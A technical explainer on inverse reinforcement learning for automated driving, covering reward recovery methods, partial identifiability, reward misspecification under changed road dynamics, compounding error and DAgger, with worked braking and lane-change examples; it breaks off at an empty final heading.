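# Reward misspecification and distribution shift in inverse reinforcement learning for driving

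## How a driving reward is recovered from human demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In driving research, the recordings come from human drivers, and researchers use the inferred reward to guide an automated car or to train the software that controls it.

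Learning a driving reward from demonstrations is appealing because most people can drive, but almost nobody can write down the trade-offs they make. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a driver weighs: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A hand-written reward needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng, both competent drivers, did not believe they could specify these weights confidently, and they observed that engineers usually adjust them by hand until the behaviour looks right.

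A car that maximises an inferred reward can still be unsafe because the reward may be wrong, the car may meet conditions missing from its training data, or small errors may compound as it drives.

### A car closing on a slower one

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second in the right-hand lane of a motorway, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 20. If neither car changes speed or lane, they will collide in eight seconds.

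The state is a description of the situation at one instant: the positions, speeds and lanes of both cars, and whatever else bears on what happens next. An action is something the automated car can do, such as braking, holding its speed or steering left. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, so it covers the physics of braking and also the driver in front, who may do something unexpected. The reward scores each state and action. A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, present this bundle in its standard form, the Markov decision process, with one more ingredient: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The best policy maximises the expected value of

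r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ affects how early the car reacts to danger on a motorway. If the software takes ten steps a second, a collision eight seconds away is 80 steps ahead. It counts for about 45% of its full weight with γ = 0.99, but only about 0.02% with γ = 0.9, so in the second case it has almost no effect on what the car does now.

Behaviour cloning uses human driving directly, by copying it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as collecting pairs of states and human actions, then adjusting a policy to minimise its average discrepancy from those actions. For a steering angle, the discrepancy is usually a squared error. For a choice among discrete actions, it is usually cross-entropy, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to what the human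 did. At 40 metres, the resulting policy does roughly what people did at that distance, but it never compares passing with staying behind.

IRL first estimates a reward under which the human choices make sense, and a planner then works out actions from that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from behavioural cloning with a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. A recovered reward might instead favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can look for anywhere. The benefit depends on the reward being correct in places without demonstrations.

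Recovering a reward from demonstrations depends on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a driver's reward determines their behaviour. The simplest model assumes the driver acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, assumes the probability of choosing an option increases exponentially with its reward, so the driver sometimes chooses worse options.

### From optimal drivers to noisy ones

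Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Two of their three algorithms need the complete policy, which gives the action in every possible state. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all that traffic recordings provide. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ng and Russell used linear programming to find one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also preferred simple rewards, so they added an adjustable penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

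Abbeel and Ng shifted the goal from recovering the expert's reward to matching the expert's behaviour. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the discounted totals of each feature it is expected to accumulate. The policy's value is w·μ, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore tries to match the expert's feature expectations. It starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies, and repeats until the margin is negligible, which can happen without it ever finding the true weights.

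Their test bed was a highway simulator similar to the example above. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and had five actions: steer to one of three lanes, or leave the road on the left or the right. Since it could not slow down, it sometimes had to drive off the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features recorded the car's lateral position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which at ten samples a second gave 1,200 samples per style. One style was to hit as many cars as possible, which was as valid an input as careful driving because the method has no built-in notion of good driving.

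Real drivers are less consistent than a researcher acting out a style. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the inconsistency into the behavioural model. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed feature totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that adds no further preference of its own. It has a simple form:

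P(trajectory) = exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over all trajectories

Here r is the total reward of a trajectory. Suppose the automated car has three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Candidate | r | exp(r) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane and pass | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Slow down and follow | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Close up, then brake hard | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

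Fitting runs this calculation in reverse, taking the probabilities from the recordings and solving for the weights behind the scores. If 50 of 100 recorded drivers changed lanes but the current weights predict 67, the algorithm lowers the weight on lane changes and recalculates the prediction. At the best fit, predicted and observed totals agree for every feature. Abbeel and Ng used the same matching condition, but this method also specifies a single distribution that satisfies it.

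The sum in the denominator is hard to compute because a road allows far too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues computed it recursively, working backwards from the end states. They applied the method to route choice, using GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh that covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. For this application, they also restricted the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, to save time and limit loops. A motorway planner with a short list of candidates makes a similar restriction, and the choice of candidates affects the probabilities. Removing the hard-braking candidate from the table raises the probability of passing from 0.67 to 0.73, even though no score changes.

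The formula makes two further assumptions that matter in traffic. The first is that an action fixes the next state. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. That is more plausible for taxi routes than for a driver who doesn't know whether the car in front will brake. The second assumption is that people choose among whole trajectories, whereas an alternative model has them choose one action at a time. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, the trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the two routes that share a turn get a quarter each and the other gets a half. A researcher who picks the wrong model will infer preferences that the drivers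 did not have.

### Neural rewards and adversarial training

A weighted sum of hand-picked features can represent only some reward functions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) describe the move to neural networks in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Wulfmeier and colleagues learned neural cost functions in 2015, on problems small enough to solve exactly. In 2016, Finn and colleagues handled larger problems by training a policy to generate sample trajectories and using them to estimate the sum over all possible trajectories. Their method was inefficient because it worked on whole trajectories.

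Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), works on single steps. It pairs a policy with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the human data:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a in state s, and f is a neural network. Training repeats three stages. First, the policy drives in simulation. Logistic regression then adjusts f so that D is high for human steps and low for the policy's own. Finally, the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). If training succeeds, human and simulated steps become indistinguishable and D converges to one half everywhere.

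An ordinary classifier would be useless as a reward by then. That is the position of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a close relative of AIRL that recovers a policy and no reward. In AIRL, D reaches one half because exp(f) has come to equal the policy's probabilities, so f still holds the information. Fu and colleagues split f further:

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

with s′ for the next state. The recovered reward is g, which they can restrict to depend on the state alone. The h terms absorb shaping, meaning additions to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged in the training environment.

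### What the car does with the reward

Rahmani and colleagues note two uses for a recovered reward: ranking trajectories that some other component has already generated, and training a new policy.

In the ranking case, the reward is a trajectory scorer that runs on the car. Several times a second, a generator proposes candidate trajectories for the next few seconds. A rule-based safety filter may discard those it classifies as dangerous. The scorer ranks the rest, and the car drives the beginning of the top-ranked trajectory before the process repeats. Because the car always takes the top candidate, it does not reproduce how often people make each choice, and it passes every time where the recorded drivers in the table pass about two times in three.

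When the recovered reward is used for training, a policy drives in simulation and receives the reward at each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. The finished car may carry only the policy. When the reward is used to score a list of candidates, its errors can do harm only through those candidates, whereas training can push a policy towards any behaviour that the simulator permits and the reward overvalues.

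### How it can go wrong

Reward misspecification is a difference between the recovered and the intended reward that changes which behaviour is best. Omitting a feature may cause it. If the features describe the car ahead but not traffic approaching from behind in the left lane, passing can score highest when it is most dangerous. Doubling every score in the table would not be misspecification, because passing would still rank first.

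Environment shift is a difference between training and deployment in roads, weather, traffic, vehicle or sensors. Even with a correct reward, a car that learned to brake on dry asphalt can fail on a wet road because its plan to slow down and follow the vehicle ahead requires more distance than is available.

The car can also create unfamiliar situations through its own driving, which is called policy-induced shift. Suppose it brakes slightly later than the people in its data and ends up 12 metres behind the slower car, though no recorded driver came closer than 20 metres. The state is new even though the road and weather are unchanged. Much of the literature uses "covariate shift" for any mismatch between training and deployment states; Rahmani and colleagues attribute it either to different starting conditions or to the policy's own deviations.

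Compounding error may follow. At a gap of 12 metres, the policy has no human example to draw on and brakes too gently. The gap then shrinks to 8 metres, where its data are no better and another mistake is even more likely. If the car reacts late once but then corrects itself, there is policy-induced shift without compounding. How fast errors can grow depends on whether the car makes such corrections.

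A rear-end collision could have any of these causes, and each needs a different fix. For example, if the reward has no feature for traffic behind the car, collecting more recordings of wet roads will not add one.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

Much of the published evidence comes from recordings, and its meaning depends on whether the test carries out the software's plans. Open-loop evaluation does not. The software plans a trajectory from a recorded moment, and the evaluator measures how far it lies from the one the human drove. The test then moves to the next recorded moment, with the car back where the human had it. A planner that leaves 30 centimetres too little room in every plan gets the same small error each time, because the car never follows the plan and so the gap never shrinks. And if the recorded driver passed a slower car, a safe plan to stay behind it scores badly.

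In closed-loop evaluation, the car carries out the planned action, either in a simulator or on a real road, and the software plans again from wherever the car ends up. Policy-induced shift and compounding error can therefore appear.

A simulator also has to move the other road users. Rahmani and colleagues observe that popular simulators do this with simple rule-based driver models or by replaying recorded trajectories, which is called log replay. Log replay closes the loop only for the automated car; other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. Suppose the human in the recording passed a slower car and a van behind kept up its speed. If the automated car slows down to follow the slower car instead, the replayed van hits it from behind, a crash that an attentive van driver would have avoided. Log replay can also leave out real hazards. Slow drivers sometimes speed up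 when they are being overtaken, but a driver who did not do so in the recording never will in the replay.

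## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about the reward

Simulations and road trials test a reward already chosen. Recordings of human driving help narrow that choice, but even unlimited recordings would be consistent with many rewards, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. Those rewards can favour different behaviour on roads the recordings do not cover. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any driving because it makes every action equally good.

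### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Potential shaping pays the car for entering a state and charges it back later. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Let Φ be 10 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Moving into the left lane now earns an extra 9.9, each further step there costs 0.1, and leaving costs 10. After discounting, the charges cancel the bonus exactly, however long the car stays. Someone who inspected the reward might conclude that drivers love the left lane, when the bonus has no effect on what they do.

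S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

Σ τ(s′|s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′|s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

Both sums run over the possible next states, and τ is the transition model. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turns one into the other. A planner that stays in that environment can use either reward. But redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, which change in the rain, so the two rewards may then rank policies differently.

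### Two rewards on a wet road

Suppose a driver approaching a queue can slow early or brake late. Slowing early scores −0.5 for lost time, whether the road is dry or wet. Braking late causes a near miss with probability 0.1 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet road, and otherwise stops the car in time.

| | Stops in time | Near miss | Late braking, dry | Late braking, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +1 | −9 | 0 | −3 |
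| Reward B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dry-road value of late braking under A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, so late braking scores half a point more than slowing early under both rewards. Under either reward, an optimal driver brakes late, and a Boltzmann-rational driver, using the exponential formula without extra scaling, brakes late 62% of the time. Dry-road recordings therefore fit both rewards equally well, no matter how many there are.

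In the rain, late braking is worth 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 under reward A, so a planner using A slows early. Under reward B, late braking is still worth 0, and a planner using B brakes late, with a 40% chance of a near miss.

The usual ways of choosing among compatible rewards do not help here. Ng and Russell's penalty, which pushes rewards towards zero, would favour B because its values are smaller. Making the reward depend on states alone, as AIRL can, does not distinguish the two, because both already depend only on the state the car ends up in.

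Real drivers may not judge risky choices by their average outcome. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people typically give losses more weight than gains. A driver who does this and has reward A might avoid late braking even on a dry road, and A and B would then produce different recordings. But an algorithm that assumes drivers care only about averages cannot use the difference, because it would attribute the caution to a lower average reward for late braking.

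### What the standard models recover when they are right

Skalse and Abate worked out how much uncertainty about the reward remains under each of the three most common behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. In their formulation of Boltzmann rationality, a parameter β multiplies the total reward expected after each action and sets how strongly the driver favours better actions. Causal entropy maximisation, which Ziebart developed in 2010, assumes that the driver maximises expected reward plus α times the entropy, or unpredictability, of their choices.

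If drivers behave exactly as either of the two noisy models assumes, unlimited recordings of them determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. On the training road, the recovered reward then ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal recovers less of the reward than assuming a noisy demonstrator. It identifies the best policies but not how the others rank. Suppose passing, following and braking hard score 2, 1 and 0. An optimal driver would still pass if the scores were 2, 0 and 1.9. But if a safety filter removes the passing candidate, a planner that ranks the remaining trajectories by the changed scores will brake hard when it should follow. This is some reason to use a noisy model for a planner that ranks candidates, whether or not people are noisy.

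All this holds only for the training environment. Skalse and Abate showed that if the transition probabilities change for even one action in one state, the rewards compatible with the recordings can include two that rank policies in opposite orders, or arbitrarily close to opposite. Changing the discount factor has the same effect wherever actions influence the next state.

In theory, the recovered reward still ranks behaviour correctly from a new starting state. This guarantee assumes that the data show what drivers do in every reachable state, so it is of little use for a car that starts 12 metres behind another if no recorded driver came closer than 20 metres.

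### When drivers do not follow the assumed model

Let f be the model that an algorithm assumes and g the process that produces the driving. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if fitting f to driving from g always yields a reward equivalent to the true one. They add three conditions to exclude odd cases: f must recover an equivalent reward when the driving does come from f, g must never produce driving that is impossible under f, and f and g must differ. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, rank all policies alike. The table gives their results.

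| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies intact | Errors that leave the whole ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate many departures from that assumption. If a driver takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, their choices don't follow the exponential formula, but the algorithm still finds a reward with the right optimal policies. This no longer holds if the most common action is a mistake by the drivers' own standards. If most people misjudge how fast they are closing on a stationary queue and brake later than they would like to, the algorithm infers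 a reward that favors braking late.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. For example, a car might pass a slower one at once, or close up behind it first and then pass. If the reward for closing up rises by 980 and the reward for passing from there falls by 1,000, the two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.98, so an algorithm that assumes 0.98 cannot distinguish the new reward from the old. At 0.99, the same changes make closing up first worth 10 points less. With the signs reversed, they make it worth 10 points more, which gives the car an incentive to tailgate. Larger changes would produce a larger distortion. Skalse and Abate found this lack of robustness surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely establish afterwards which one a person used.

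A wrong transition model causes similar trouble through redistribution. Suppose people with reward A drive on the wet road, where late braking is worth −3 to them, and an analyst mistakenly uses the dry-road probabilities. The algorithm then looks for rewards x for stopping and y for a near miss that satisfy 0.9x + 0.1y = −3. It might return +1 and −39, or −3 for both. With either pair, a planner slows early on dry roads too, where the drivers would brake late. The car is then too cautious, though the opposite mistake would make it too bold. The model must also use the probabilities that drivers act on, so an analyst who has measured the road's grip perfectly still has the wrong model if the drivers misjudged it.

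A better model of human choice would not necessarily solve this problem. The proof applies to any model in which redistributing the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. That includes most sensible models, because redistribution does not change the expected value of any policy.

### Small mistakes and large errors

The 2023 results concern exact equivalence, so they don't rule out that a nearly correct transition model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate themselves presumed this at the time.

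Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the discount factor or transition model is even slightly wrong, the common models of demonstrator behavior cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so the inferred reward could be about as far from the true one as a randomly chosen reward.

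One example is a grid on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. When the grid is slippery, choosing "right" takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward pays +1 for each of those three movements and −1 for each of their leftward mirror images. A second reward pays −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward movements. On the slippery grid, both rewards average +1 for choosing "right", since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and observers could not tell them apart from the agent's behavior. On a grid with good grip, where the agent never slips diagonally, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

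Small errors in the observations can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If a small change in the reward always produces a small change in behaviour, as in both noisy models, then some very different rewards must produce nearly identical behaviour. Suppose passing is worth 0.01 points more than following. With β = 1 and only those two options, drivers pass 50.25% of the time. If following is worth 0.01 points more instead, they pass 49.75% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 percentage points would take about 40,000 recorded choices, and any slight flaw in the behavioural model could reverse the inferred preference.

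Skalse and Abate concede that this case is not too worrying on its own, because few people have rewards so close to zero. But requiring the reward to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because shaping can supply nearly all of that size while the small remainder still determines the behaviour.

### How much the theorems prove about a real planner

The negative results describe worst cases, so they do not imply that a typical recovered reward is no better than chance. A model loses its guarantee if it fails on a single pair of rewards, even if it does well on nearly every other pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and describe a probabilistic alternative. If the true reward very probably belongs to some restricted set, the algorithm searches only that set, and the model is robust within it, then the recovered reward is very probably close to the true one.

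Still, bad pairs can arise from a simple omission. Reward B lacks a term for near misses, and an engineer could easily leave that feature out.

The positive and negative results both effectively assume unlimited data. Real recordings are limited, which leaves further gaps, especially about dangerous manoeuvres. If 1,000 recorded drivers all avoid a manoeuvre, a penalty of 8 points explains this almost as well as a penalty of 800, because with β = 1 a driver facing the 8-point penalty would attempt it only about once in 3,000 times. But if the manoeuvre also offered a gain of 10 points, it would be worth attempting under the smaller penalty and not under the larger one.

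*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for finite data, with separate terms for errors in estimating the drivers' policy and in the later calculation of values. The bounds assume that drivers choose according to the maximum-entropy model. If they do not, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one the drivers follow. A narrow error bar around a recovered driving reward therefore does not show that the behavioural model is right.

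The theorems also assume a single decision-maker who sees the whole situation, whereas a driver shares the road with others and cannot see around a parked van. The positive guarantees therefore do not automatically extend to traffic. The counterexamples are more likely to carry over, because a road with one car and nothing hidden is a special case of the general driving problem.

Skalse and Abate wrote mainly about inferring what people want. If the aim is only to imitate drivers on the same roads, the reward need not match anybody's preferences, and much of the ambiguity is harmless. A car that is supposed to handle rain, new junctions and unfamiliar drivers needs a reward that ranks its options correctly under conditions that differ from the recordings, though this need not be the driver's own reward.

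### Recording under different conditions

The most direct remedy is to watch people drive where the transition probabilities differ. In the braking example, dry-road recordings give the equation 0.9x + 0.1y = 0. If the analyst knows β and the penalty for slowing early, wet-road recordings of drivers with reward A add a second equation, 0.6x + 0.4y = −3. Only x = 1 and y = −9 satisfy both equations, so the recordings rule out reward B.

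This works in theory beyond the toy case. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, under entropy-based models, a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transfers only to environments that are similar enough in the respects that the data identify. It cites earlier proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics resolve the ambiguity. It contributes algorithms that choose under which of the available dynamics an expert should demonstrate next, with bounds on how many demonstrations they need.

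Estimation errors matter much more when the road conditions are similar. On a damp road, with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, late braking under A is worth −0.1. If the analyst estimates this value as zero, an error of 0.1, the solution is x = 0 and y = 0, which is reward B. The same error on the wet road changes the near-miss penalty only from −9 to −8.7.

Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity, but Skalse and Abate note that they assumed the reward depends on the state and the action, not on the outcome. If each outcome has its own reward, the reward for a collision becomes a third unknown in the braking example, and two kinds of road no longer provide enough equations.

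Recording several drivers helps in the same way if they face different dynamics. A loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a car, so its driver has different odds of stopping in time on the same dry road. Recording a thousand more people in similar cars reduces the sampling error but not the ambiguity about the reward.

For a driving company this is probably the most useful of the theoretical remedies, because a fleet can record driving in rain, in snow and in several cities. But the analyst has to know how likely a near miss is in each condition, or at least how likely the drivers thought it was. The drivers must also share one reward across conditions, which may not hold if people who dislike driving in the rain stay at home.

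### Restricting the form of the reward

Driving researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. A near miss then has the same weight wherever it occurs, so different situations on one dry road can provide several equations for the weights. Suppose merging into a tight gap succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a near miss with probability 0.3, while waiting has a reward of −0.5. If a successful merge has the same reward as stopping in time, the expected reward of merging is −2 under reward A and 0 under reward B. Drivers with reward A mostly wait, and drivers with reward B mostly merge. Recordings of these decisions on a dry road therefore distinguish the two rewards, and so reveal how the car should brake in the rain.

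The restriction has to be true of the actual reward. If people mind a near miss more at motorway speed than in a merging queue, a weight shared across both situations will be wrong in both. Skalse and Abate found that restricting the set of rewards leaves their positive results essentially unchanged but can remove the counterexamples behind the negative ones. In their example, only one transition is rewarded, so the discount factor doesn't affect the best policy. No restriction that simple fits driving. An incomplete list of features can also exclude the true reward from the set.

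### Learning how drivers err

Another reply is to learn the behavioural model from data, but the same behaviour can fit different rewards. A driver who brakes late might be content with small gaps, or might want large gaps and misjudge distance. A planner with accurate sensors should copy the braking in the first case and correct it in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a single stream of behaviour is generally not enough to distinguish such explanations. An algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model will always have degenerate solutions available.

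Methods that learn the behavioural model therefore need information beyond the demonstrations. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to train a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, then uses the model to predict the reward behind new behaviour. In principle, this approach can handle people who make systematic mistakes. Applying it to driving would require researchers to collect such pairs, perhaps by paying participants in a simulator according to a fixed score, and to show that the participants' mistakes resemble those of drivers on real roads.

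The same paper also cites a proof that when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are, arbitrarily small errors in a learned model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters. This is also a worst-case result, and a large parameter error does not necessarily change which manoeuvre ranks first. But the result means that a small average error in predicting drivers' behaviour does not establish that the recovered reward is correct.

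### Averaging over the rewards that remain

A planner still has to act when no further data or structure is available. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they choose a policy in this situation. Best-case methods use any reward compatible with the demonstrations and rely on it being the right one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss over the compatible rewards. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of those rewards.

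Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but they found that a popular weighting, which treats all rewards between −1 and +1 as equally likely, makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen any data. They replaced it with a set of rewards that favours no policy in advance. The best plan on average is then the best plan for the centroid of the compatible rewards, meaning their mean. For a Boltzmann-rational driver, and after rescaling, the centroid has a short formula:

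r(s, a) = log [π(a|s) / highest probability of any action in s]

Here π is the driver's own policy. The most common action scores 0 and rarer ones score less. One can estimate these scores from recordings, without a simulator. If the behavioural model is correct, planning with them in the original environment gives a plan that is optimal under the true reward.

In the braking example, the formula gives 0 for late braking, which drivers chose 62% of the time, and log(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.5 for slowing early. These values are reward B, and a car using them on the wet road brakes late.

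This happens because dry-road recordings also fit a reward C that gives −1 for stopping in time and +9 for a near miss, and A and C cancel out in the averaging. Treating the wet road as a separate set of states, which no recorded driver visited, does not fix this, because the algorithms then give every action there the same reward and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They recorded an expert on one 10 × 10 grid and reversed the direction of the arrow actions on another. The resulting policies largely replayed the expert's actions, even though "right" now moved the agent left. Replaying the usual action would be the wrong response for a car on a surface with different grip. The method so far works only with a finite table of states, and Lazzati and Metelli leave open which applications it suits.

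Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss is not automatically safer. If A and B are the only candidate rewards, slowing early in the rain loses at most 0.5 and braking late can lose 2.5, so the rule selects slowing early. If C is added, under which braking late in the rain is worth +3, slowing early can lose 3.5. That is more than the 2.5 for braking late, so the rule now selects braking late.

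Every engineer knows that a near miss is worse than stopping in time, but the dry-road recordings do not contain this fact. Adding it helps in both cases. It excludes C and leaves rewards of x for stopping and −9x for a near miss, with x above zero. Late braking in the rain is then worth −3x, and slowing early is better whenever x is more than one sixth. Dry-road recordings of this one decision contain no information about x, so its value has to come from other situations, wet-road driving or an engineer's judgement.

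## Why small errors grow when the car acts on its own plans

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding errors can make the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert grow with the square of the length of the drive.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each given a penalty between 0 and 1. A penalty of 1 might be for spending a tenth of a second dangerously close to another car. A cloned policy chooses a different action from the human in a fraction ε of the situations on the human's own drives. For simplicity, assume the human always does the same thing in the same situation.

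1. While the human drives, the chance that the policy would disagree at least once in T decisions is at most Tε.
2. If the policy drives instead, it meets the same situations as the human until its first disagreement. Its chance of ever leaving the human's path is therefore also at most Tε.
3. Off that path, the policy may have no relevant examples. In the worst case every remaining decision costs 1, which adds at most T.

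The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

At ten decisions a second, a 10-second drive has T = 100 decisions. With an error of 0.001 per decision, the policy leaves the human's path in at most 10% of drives and then loses at most 100, so the bound on its expected loss is 10. If each mistake added a loss of 1 and had no further effect, the expected total would be Tε, or 0.1. On a 20-second drive, the linear figure doubles to 0.2, while the quadratic bound rises to 40. At 100 seconds, the quadratic bound reaches 1,000, which is the loss from getting every decision wrong, so it is no longer informative.

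The figure of 10 is an upper bound, and most policies should do better. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the same argument gives about 5, because a late mistake has fewer steps left to affect. Still, growth of this kind occurs in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a mistake persists until another one reverses it. For 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the example's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

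### Asking the human about the policy's own mistakes

More recordings of good driving may not help, because good drivers seldom get into the situations that a bad policy creates. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, that collects examples in those situations:

1. Record a human driving and train a policy to copy them.
2. Let the policy drive and record the situations it gets into.
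3. Ask the human what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After one round, a policy that brakes late and ends up 12 metres behind another car would have an example of what to do at that distance. After enough rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" reports a test of DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy set the steering five times a second, based on a small image of the game. Ordinary behavioral cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

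The theory behind DAgger depends on how easily a good driver can recover from a mistake. The recoverability constant u is the most that one decision by the policy can add to the total cost if the human drives the rest of the way. If the policy makes the first 40 decisions in one drive and the first 41 in another, and the human finishes both, their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance that the policy and the human disagree on the 41st decision. Adding up all T such comparisons shows that the policy's expected total cost exceeds the human's by at most uTε.

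Here ε is the error on the policy's own drives, which is why the algorithm has to collect data from those drives. If a careful driver needs three seconds to rebuild a safe gap, u is at most 30 and the bound for the ten-second drive is 3. If the wrong decision causes a collision, which no driver can undo, u can be as large as 100 and the bound is back at 10.

DAgger also needs a policy class that can fit all the accumulated answers. Its guarantee depends on the lowest error that any single policy in the class achieves on them, and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Somebody also has to supply the answers, which *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes as impractical in many settings, because a person must give quick, precise control inputs without being in control.

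### Planning back from an unfamiliar state

A planner that uses a recovered reward can respond to the 12-metre gap even though the recorded driving contains no example of it. If the reward penalises short gaps, the car drops back.

For this to work, the reward has to be correct for a 12-metre gap. If all the recorded gaps were 20 metres or more, the reward at 12 metres is extrapolated. A penalty that rises steadily as the gap shrinks will probably extrapolate in the right direction, but a neural network fitted to the same recordings could assign almost any reward to a 12-metre gap.

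The planner also has to predict the car's motion correctly. Suppose the car is closing on the one in front at 5 metres per second, and the planner assumes it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Under that assumption, the car needs 2.5 metres to match the other car's speed, so a reward that penalises lost time might favour waiting to brake until the gap is 4 metres. On ice that allows only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 6.25 metres. Replanning every tenth of a second won't help if the planner keeps using the wrong estimate of grip until the gap is too short.

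### Matching totals instead of actions

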